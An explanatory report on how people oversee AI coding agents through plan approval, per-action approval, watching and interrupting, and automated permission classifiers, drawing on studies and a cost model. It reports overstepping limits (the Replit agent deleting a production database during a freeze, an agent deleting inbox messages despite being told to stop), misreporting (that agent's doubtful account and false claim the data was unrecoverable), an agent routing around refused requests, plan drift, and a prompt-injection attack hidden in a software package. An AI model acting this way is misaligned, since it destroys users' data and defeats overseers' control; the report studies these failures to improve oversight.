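In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a platform for building apps from plain-language descriptions, deleted a production database during a declared freeze. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had asked for something close to plan approval. According to SFist (2025), the agent had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." SaaStr adds that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But these were only instructions, and SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze on the platform. The agent also had direct access to the live data because the app used one database for previews, testing and production.

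As heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without a reliable record of why it acted. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. SaaStr describes this as an attempt at concealment, but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made the answer up. The app was a demonstration, although it contained real data.

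Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund, promised an investigation and pointed to the platform's one-click restore. Replit had also started separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically", Masad said, according to Tom's Hardware. In response to complaints about the freeze, he announced a "planning/chat-only mode" that would let users discuss their app without risking its code.

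Replit (2025) introduced this as Plan mode on 5 September. Users could draw up a to-do list with the agent and then switch to build mode to carry it out. Replit's *Plan mode* describes it as a way to get guidance without modifying the project's code or data.

Separating the databases was the more direct remedy, because it keeps the agent away from live data even if the agent ignores its instructions. Plan mode would have let Lemkin keep discussing the app during the freeze. If the software enforces plan mode, it acts as a freeze until the user leaves it to resume building. SaaStr also doubted that the mode would enforce a freeze.

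Another page of Replit's documentation describes planning without a separate mode. Users ask for a plan in ordinary language, and must explicitly tell the agent if they don't want it to implement the plan. As described, this approach again relies on the agent to follow an instruction.

### What a reviewer can judge from a plan

A reasonably specific plan lets the reviewer judge four things. The first to check is the goal, because only the user knows what they meant.

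The reviewer can also check which files, systems and people the work will affect, and whether the steps are in the right order. For example, listing branches before deleting them gives someone a chance to inspect the list, and a backup is useful only if it is made before the risky step. Finally, the reviewer can look for irreversible steps, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending an email.

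The plan usually doesn't contain the exact commands, and even a reviewer who knows the tools well can't check commands the agent hasn't written yet. "Update the database" could describe a harmless command or a destructive one, and the name `db:push` doesn't suggest that it can delete data.

A plan also can't include facts the agent hasn't discovered. If the Replit agent was reacting to a database that unexpectedly looked empty, probably no plan would have included its response. A reviewer can partly deal with such surprises by asking for stopping conditions, such as requiring the agent to stop if a branch contains work that exists nowhere else.

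A plan that looks good may still fail. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade plans for simulated household tasks from 0 to 3. The grades barely predicted whether the agent succeeded, with correlations no stronger than 0.18 in any setting. This may be partly because most plans got similar, high grades. A person who knows the task might also be a better judge. Still, the result is a reason not to treat approval as a forecast of success. Approval is better suited to confirming the goal and setting limits on the work.

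### Do people read plans more closely than commands?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. Another possible explanation is that plans need changing more often.

Let *f* be the share of proposals that a user would reject if they understood them fully, and *s* the chance that the user notices the problem. If users rarely reject good proposals by mistake, the rejection rate is roughly

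*f* × *s*.

The rate for plans is 13 times the rate for single actions. Closer scrutiny is unlikely to explain the entire gap, because *f* would then have to be the same for both. Since *s* can't be greater than 1, *f* must be at least 39% for plans. It's hard to believe that *f* is that high for single actions when Anthropic thinks most permission requests are for safe, routine commands.

Suppose instead that users would object to 10% of single actions if they understood them. A 3% rejection rate would then mean that they notice 30% of the problems. Even if they noticed every problem in a plan, they would be only about 3.3 times as likely to notice a problem in a plan as in a single action. If they would object to just 5% of single actions, they would be only about 1.7 times as likely. So the higher rate of problems in plans must account for a large part of the gap.

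Such a difference could arise simply because a plan contains many decisions. If each decision had an independent 3% chance of rejection, a plan with 16 of them would be rejected about 39% of the time, even if users scrutinized each decision no more closely. The two kinds of rejection may also mean different things. A user who likes most of a plan but wants one step changed has to choose "keep planning", and Anthropic doesn't report how many rejections were small revisions like this.

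These calculations don't rule out that users check plans more closely than permission requests. Someone who has chosen plan mode presumably intends to read the plan, whereas permission requests interrupt other work. To measure the difference, researchers would need to plant errors in both plans and commands and see how many errors users catch in each. Anthropic has done this for commands but reports no equivalent test for plans. In He and colleagues' experiment, most people who saw the faulty currency plan trusted it, which suggests that readers can miss errors in plans too.

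Plan approval still has one advantage in these figures. Users send back 39% of plans, before the agent has changed anything, but refuse 3% of permission requests. A plan takes longer to read than a command, but each interruption is much more likely to lead to a correction.

### Plan drift after approval

In a simple agent loop, little prevents the agent from skipping, adding or reordering steps in an approved plan. The plan is text in the model's input, and the software runs whichever permitted action the model writes next, whether or not it matches the plan.

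Oota and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing three arrangements. In one, the agent had no declared plan and chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. In another, the model wrote a plan and the same agent loop received it as text, with nothing to enforce it. In the last, the plan determined how execution ran. The model chose one of four planning patterns, and the software passed the task to a program built for that pattern:

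- **Predefined:** the agent follows a fixed plan without revising it.
- **Sequential:** the agent revises the remaining steps after each result.
- **Hierarchical:** one part of the system divides the task into subgoals and delegates them to others.
- **Search:** the agent carries out several candidate plans, and a model judge selects the best result.

The experiments used three models and four benchmarks: ALFWorld (134 simulated household tasks), Mind2Web (1,341 web tasks), WebArena (204 web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (500 software problems). No person approved any of the plans.

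When nothing enforced the plan, agents often failed to carry out every declared step in order, even though the test allowed extra actions in between. Depending on the model, they followed the full sequence in 22% to 27% of runs on ALFWorld, 28% to 45% on Mind2Web and 12% to 25% on SWE-bench. The rate was higher on WebArena, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as 42% to 68% in its table and 66% to 69% in its text.

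Agents followed longer plans less reliably. On ALFWorld, they kept to the plan's order in 37% to 50% of runs with plans of four or five steps, but in only 5% to 21% of runs with six or seven steps. Some decline is unavoidable because a longer plan offers more chances to miss a step. Harder tasks may also produce longer plans.

These percentages are rough. A program matched actions to planned steps, and its agreement with two human annotators was only 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other hardly better, at 0.35. People can evidently disagree about whether an agent followed its plan, so it is important that plans are specific.

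The next table shows the percentage of tasks each arrangement completed successfully. The researchers also ran every pattern on every task, so the table includes the predefined pattern and the best single pattern for each model.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Unenforced plan | Predefined plan, enforced | Model's chosen pattern, enforced | Best single pattern, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
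| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44 | 48 | 56 | 72 | 92 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 54 | 54 | 55 | 67 | 80 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 11 | 15 | 52 | 56 | 60 (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 (search) |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 (search) |
| Mind2Web, Gemma-4-26B | 5 | 4 | 15 | 11 | 15 (predefined) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 36 | 37 | 42 | 44 (hierarchical) |
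| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 18 | 22 | 30 | 31 | 33 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-26B | 13 | 13 | 25 | 26 | 29 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46 | 47 | 37 | 46 | 58 (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B | 33 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 58 (search) |
| WebArena, Gemma-4-26B | 32 | 30 | 29 | 43 | 38 (hierarchical) |

Writing a plan without enforcing it made little difference. Success rose in six of the twelve comparisons and fell in the other six, mostly by small amounts. Success was higher in ten of the twelve when the model's chosen pattern controlled execution.

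The largest gain that Oota and colleagues highlight, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, is a poor guide to what plan approval can achieve, because it comes from the search pattern, which gets several attempts at each task. Search still beat three attempts by an agent without a plan, by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. But an agent that deletes the wrong branches can't simply try another plan, as it could in a simulated home that can be reset between attempts.

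The predefined pattern most closely matches a plan that a person has approved and the agent must follow. Its advantage over an unenforced plan was often much smaller. With DeepSeek, success rose from 48% to 56% on ALFWorld but fell from 47% to 37% on WebArena. All three models did better on ALFWorld with the sequential pattern, which let them revise the remaining steps, but results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Forcing an agent to follow its original plan can therefore prevent useful corrections as well as harmful drift.

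Enforcing the order of steps doesn't ensure the agent finishes them, either. With the predefined pattern on ALFWorld, agents completed every planned step within their action limit in only 54% to 73% of tasks.

### Which changes need fresh approval

Requiring approval for every change would give the user a stream of requests much like those in action approval, while requiring none would let the agent replace the plan with a different one. A sensible rule is to ask again when a change affects the goal, scope, irreversible steps or safeguards that the user relied on when approving the plan.

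Suppose a user has approved a plan to list the local branches, save a backup and delete those that the team has already merged.

| Change during execution | Example | Fresh approval? |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | Rename the remaining branches | Yes |
| Wider scope | Delete branches on the shared server | Yes |
| New irreversible step | Delete a branch with unmerged work after the backup fails | Yes |
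| Missing safeguard | Skip the backup | Yes |
| New access or destination | Use a colleague's credentials, or send the backup to an outside service | Yes |
| New method with the same effects | Delete the listed branches one at a time | No, but report it |
| Less work than planned | Leave a branch alone because its status is unclear | No, but report it |
| Extra reading | Check when someone last changed a branch | No |

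Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode blocks by default includes further candidates, such as production deployments and mass deletion in cloud storage. Under the same list, an agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but it can generally delete a stored resource it didn't create only if the user has named that resource.

The agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether a change is important, because an agent that has misunderstood the plan may not notice when it departs from the plan. CoCo Desktop's agent doesn't switch back to plan mode while carrying out an approved plan. The user can cancel the build, and the agent can later resume from the last completed step, but the user has to notice the problem first.

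Claude Code users can add a rule that requires their approval before particular commands run, such as those that send changes to a server. The rule applies every time such a command is used, even if the use was part of the plan.

A program can detect drift on its own only if the plan contains limits it can check each action against. If the approved plan lists 14 branches, the program can let the agent delete those and stop it if it tries to delete another. If the plan is only "Delete stale branches", the program has no list to check each deletion against.

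## Supervised execution: approving actions one at a time or watching and interrupting

When an agent may depart from its plan, the user can supervise its actions instead. With action approval, the user permits or refuses each tool call, and so can stop a step that was not in the plan. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found runtime approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

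The other option is to watch the agent as it runs and interrupt if something looks wrong. Strictly speaking, an agent that doesn't wait for approval is working autonomously, but many experienced users supervise their agents this way.

Both methods depend on a person noticing the rare action that shouldn't go ahead. Experiments on action approval suggest that people often miss it, but there is much less evidence about people who watch and interrupt.

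### What action approval asks of the reviewer

The reviewer has to understand what a command will do, which is hard when the text doesn't reveal it, as with `make clean`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives another example, `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 incident reports in that study, 31 involved approval prompts that showed commands but not their effects on files.

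The reviewer also has to know what happened earlier. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, emailing a spreadsheet to a supplier is harmless unless the agent has just copied customer records into it.

Finally, the reviewer has to stay alert through a long series of harmless requests. Wang and colleagues say that a single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes 20 seconds. The user would then spend about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command, and could easily start to skim.

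This decline in attention as requests pile up is called approval fatigue, and users describe it themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found reviewing requests exhausting, and another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

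Practitioners try to save their attention for risky requests. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This strategy is reasonable when dangerous requests look dangerous, but it can miss one that looks routine, such as `python3 setup.py`.

Even a correct refusal may achieve less than the user hopes, because it blocks one action and not the agent's approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued with another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that method respected the limits they had tried to set.

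### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a direct comparison between human reviewers and Claude Code's auto mode. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but it never ran.

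The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest of this table.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. A person who saw only the few commands that auto mode was unsure about might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

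Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the timing of the commands. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on.

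These figures may not apply directly to ordinary work. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a careless click couldn't damage anything they cared about. They were also less likely than a project's owner to know which commands were out of place.

The planted commands may have favoured auto mode too. Anthropic doesn't explain who selected them or how, and a classifier should do well on commands that resemble the ones its rules describe. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment didn't test cases where the danger depends on what the user meant. Auto mode did badly on those cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

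These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they would have to be very large to reverse the result. Auto mode probably catches more of the obviously dangerous commands than a typical person clicking through prompts does.

Auto mode is still not safe. Willison agrees that it is better than constantly asking people for approval, but objects that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous actions, or 116 commands in this experiment. He also describes an attack that he doesn't think any version of auto mode could stop. A third-party software package includes instructions for the agent to download model files before running the package's tests, and the program that supposedly downloads them steals data. A human reviewer would probably approve the command too, because it looks like ordinary preparation.

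Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covered real projects, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

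### When people expect threats

People do much better when they are looking for threats. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about one threat in three.

Players knew the game was testing them, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Wauters notes that threats are rare in everyday work. Denying a command is a sensible guess when a third of them are dangerous, but doing this at work would block mostly harmless commands. Only 35% of players caught every threat, and some of them did so by blocking nearly everything. About 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

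Players were much more likely to miss a dangerous command if it didn't look dangerous. They missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine, but 35% of those that reached beyond the project, for example to read stored passwords. Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 65% of them approved. The command runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, just above the prompt, included the full script, but most players either didn't read the script or didn't recognise what it did.

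Players also blocked safe commands. For example, 45% refused `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files. Perhaps they refused it because it resembles the notorious command for deleting everything.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds each supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language.

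| | Anthropic's experiment | Wauters's game | Yan's study, approving every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed? | 1,053 paid testers | Players of a public browser game | 34 people without software backgrounds |
| How common were the requests to refuse? | One per session | About 34% of commands | 7 of 18 actions |
| How many did people refuse? | 13.6% | About 66% | 59.6% |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature, but the lowest rate came from the experiment in which danger was rarest and testers had no warning of it. That experiment is the closest to normal use in these respects.

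Yan's results also need a different interpretation, because approving an action outside the task isn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Some may have thought the call was a good idea. Only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Filtering out harmless requests may not help people judge the rest better. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight actions automatically and left the participant to decide the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants refused 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than people who saw all 18 requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, though, so filtering could still help over a full working day.

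### How users weaken approval themselves

Users can get fewer prompts by granting a standing permission, which lets an agent repeat a type of action without asking. The simplest way is to click "don't ask again". Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either done this for shell commands or used bypassPermissions, a mode with almost no checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

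Users can also write rules that permit particular commands. In June 2026, about half of command-line users had such a rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, though it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. One common rule of this kind lets the agent run any Python program, which permits almost everything because the agent can write a program to delete files or send data elsewhere.

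A standing permission also outlasts the situation that made it seem safe. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that products have no systematic way to narrow it again. Someone who lets an agent run any Python program during a harmless experiment may later give the same agent access to customer records, having forgotten that the rule exists.

Auto-approval appears in reports of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found it in 80 of its 290 incident reports, more than twice as many as involved uninformative prompts. These users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show how often auto-approval causes harm, because they leave out sessions where it did no harm.

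Product design is partly responsible for this choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offered only one alternative to frequent prompts, an automatic reviewer that users could barely control.

Past approvals are also a poor guide to what users want. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read anything. A tool that learned from this person's approvals would approve the kinds of actions they had been too busy to check.

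Ideally, people would decide their limits calmly before the work begins. Yan tested this by asking a third group to set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. For each kind, participants chose whether the assistant should always do it, never do it or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, postponing most of the decisions.

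When asked, they approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. In this group, 60% of the actions outside the task went ahead, compared with 40% among people who approved every action individually. Of the 148 that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "always" rule, and people approved the other 133 when asked.

It is unclear why setting rules led to more approvals. Participants may have felt that the rules already protected them, but Yan didn't test this explanation. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. Still, the result suggests that users may approve an action even if they earlier set an "ask" rule for it.

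### Watching and interrupting

Claude Code users tend to approve actions individually less often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

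More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they monitor its work and step in when necessary instead of approving each action.

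The same figures can look less reassuring, because even though the interruption rate nearly doubled, about 91% of turns still ran uninterrupted, and the data can't show whether anybody was watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported the figures under a heading that said experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The increase may have other causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The change in approval habits could also explain it, because users who turn off approval requests can no longer correct the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Finally, users who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

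Users seem to interrupt mostly to manage the quality and speed of the work. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, although some corrections may have prevented one.

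Salerno and colleagues found a similar mix of habits. In their survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52% checked the result at the end. But 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so some presumably do all of these at different times.

Interrupting works best when mistakes develop slowly. A user who sees the agent editing the wrong part of a program can stop it and discard the changes, but a deletion can finish before anyone reads the command. Some agents also keep going after being told to stop. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop button that the software enforces is more dependable than a message to the model.

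Watching also becomes harder as agents work for longer. The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, which most people could follow. But by early January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone running several agents at once would find it even harder to follow each one.

An agent can reduce the need for constant watching by stopping when it is uncertain. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Stopping lets the user make a particular decision, but only if the agent recognises that there is one to make. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

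### Automation bias and vigilance

Researchers in aviation, medicine and industry studied similar problems long before language-model agents existed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as clinicians' tendency to accept an automated system's guidance and stop looking for evidence themselves. The bias is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case normal. A permission prompt can create a similar bias, because the agent usually presents the command as an ordinary next step.

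A related problem is automation complacency, in which a person monitors a system too little and misses its failures. People are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift. All three conditions can apply to a programmer supervising a capable agent late in the day while working on something else.

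*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have observed complacency in both experts and novices. It also describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. If this applies to agents, then as an agent improves and its dangerous actions become rarer, the person reviewing them becomes more likely to miss each one.

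Research on vigilance, the ability to sustain attention, helps explain why testers did worse later in Anthropic's sessions. A dangerous command among 50 harmless ones is a rare, unpredictable signal, and according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people get significantly worse at detecting such signals the longer they spend on a task.

These findings fit the growth of automatic approval among experienced users, since each harmless session gives them another reason to trust the agent. The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily contradict this, because most interruptions deal with common, visible problems, such as a wrong technical assumption or a stuck agent. A user can be good at noticing these and still miss a rare command that leaks a password.

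Watching can also leave users less prepared to intervene. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that automation turns operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, who become less able to predict what the system will do. If the system fails, they may struggle to find the cause and choose the right response. A user who interrupts an agent after 40 minutes, for example, has to work out what it has already changed before correcting it.

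None of the studies of coding agents planted a dangerous action in a session that someone was watching, so it is unknown whether experienced users who watch and interrupt would catch more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught by approving commands one at a time.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Salerno and colleagues suggest ways to make these reviews more useful, including showing whether and how an action can be undone, and requiring extra confirmation if it can't. They also want users who refuse a request to be able to rule out the entire approach, so that the agent doesn't look for another way to do the same thing.

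## How the choice of mode affects safety and usefulness

Each mode provides a chance to catch certain failures, but takes time. The table lists the checks that each mode provides for the five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Automated checks (autonomous planning) | Drafting together (assisted planning) | Plan approval (supervised planning) | Action approval (supervised planning) | What can pass all of them |
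|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | Rarely catch it, because most take the goal as given | Catches it if the user or the agent raises the point | Catches it if the plan is specific | Sometimes, if the command shows the wrong target | An ambiguity that nobody notices and no command reveals |
| Invalid plan | Catch it if there is a formal description, otherwise only in part | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely, because each step can look sensible | A false assumption about the starting state |
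| Plan drift | Only if the plan contains limits that a program can test | No | No | Sometimes, if the user remembers the plan | A departure made up of ordinary-looking actions |
| Overreach | Often, unless the user's consent is unclear | In part, if the user states limits in advance | Only if the plan mentions the excessive step | Sometimes | An action that an earlier, vague approval seems to cover |
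| Hijacking | Often | No | No | Sometimes | A harmful command that looks like routine preparation |

No single mode protects against every kind of failure. Drafting and plan approval end before the agent can drift or be hijacked, so they can't catch either problem. Automated checks run throughout the task but can't detect when the agent has misread the user's goal. Guarding against both a misread goal and a hijacked agent therefore requires combining modes, for example by settling the goal on a draft and then letting the agent work in a sandbox with a classifier.

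Nothing the reviewer reads would expose the failures in the last column, so a second reviewer who reads the same command will probably miss them too. Showing the reviewer different information, such as the names of the branches that a command would delete, helps more than adding a second reviewer.

### A simple cost model

One way to compare modes is to add up what each is expected to cost:

expected loss = Σ pᵢ · mᵢ · hᵢ + T + F

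Here pᵢ is the expected number of failures of kind i, mᵢ is the chance that the check misses one, and hᵢ is the harm if it goes ahead. T is the time people spend reviewing, and F is the time lost to false alarms. hᵢ, T and F are all measured in hours of work.

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 200 actions per run, with an average of 0.4 dangerous actions per run (two in every five runs). Each dangerous action that goes ahead takes ten hours to fix, and each false alarm wastes a minute.

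The catch rates for ordinary clicking (13.6%) and auto mode (89%) come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% comes from Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation. The careful reviewer is a hypothetical person who catches 80% of dangerous actions by taking 20 seconds on each request instead of five.

| Check | Dangerous actions let through | Reviewing time | False alarms | Expected loss |
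|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | None | None | 4.0 hours |
| Person clicking through prompts | 0.35 | 17 minutes | Unknown | 3.7 hours |
| Careful reviewer | 0.08 | 67 minutes | Unknown | 1.9 hours |
| Auto mode | 0.04 | None | 0.8 | 0.45 hours |
| Auto mode and careful reviewer | 0.01 | 67 minutes | At least 0.8 | 1.2 hours |

Clicking through prompts is barely better than no check. It also takes about five hours to stop one dangerous action, while careful reading takes three and a half.

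Auto mode does better than even the careful reviewer, because it misses fewer dangerous actions and takes none of the user's time. Adding the careful reviewer to auto mode would be worthwhile only if a dangerous action did as much harm as losing more than about 32 hours of the user's time. That figure assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic, because testers in the experiment refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

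Auto mode can lose its advantage over the careful reviewer when the danger depends on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed. At that rate, it would let through 0.28 dangerous actions, for a loss of about 2.8 hours. A careful reviewer who still caught 80% would lose 1.9 hours, and would be the better choice whenever a dangerous action caused a loss of more than about five and a half hours. The person who wrote the request could plausibly catch 80%, because they know what they meant, but a colleague would be less likely to.

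The ranking also reverses if auto mode's misses are much more harmful than the reviewer's. If each of auto mode's misses caused a loss of 100 hours, while each of the reviewer's still caused a loss of ten, auto mode's loss would rise to 4.4 hours. The average catch rate doesn't reflect this difference, since it counts a deleted test file and a deleted customer database as one miss each.

The least realistic assumption in the table may be that a person can keep up an 80% catch rate through 200 requests. They are more likely to manage it for ten.

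### What happened in real use

The most direct field evidence on safety comes from Anthropic, which compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale where 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

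These percentages describe only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, so they depend on how much harmless activity the system flags in each mode. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, including 24 harmful ones that the system flags. If the system flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions in total but only 381 manual ones, the harm rates would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The bias could also hide part of a real difference. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, and sessions weren't randomly assigned to modes.

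The evidence on output is weaker. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, but doesn't specify the comparison group or period. Heavy users may be more likely to adopt auto mode, which could explain the difference. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality, or how much time colleagues spend reviewing them.

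In *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This follows almost directly from the design of auto mode, which removes most of the interruptions. At Gusto, a software company quoted in the same article, about 10% of sessions included an action that auto mode refused, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal, so the figure can't show how many refusals were correct.

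Anthropic also found that, among its own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because the agent had improved, so the figures don't show that fewer interventions caused the higher success rate.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that, in the same study, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person.

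If people are the bottleneck, every unnecessary approval delays work. But Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting time can also include time not spent reviewing. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, counts the whole gap between the last recorded event and the user's next message, which would include a lunch break.

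Independent data on speed and quality are scarce. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, describes a more careful measure than counting pull requests. A language model reads the record of a session and estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimate excludes abandoned work and time spent fixing trivial bugs that the agent introduced. METR checked the model's estimates against 34 made by humans. To compare modes, researchers would have to apply a similar measure to users randomly assigned to each mode.

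The Plan-Then-Execute experiment did assign people at random, but its agent was too weak for the results to say much about current products.

### Choosing by action

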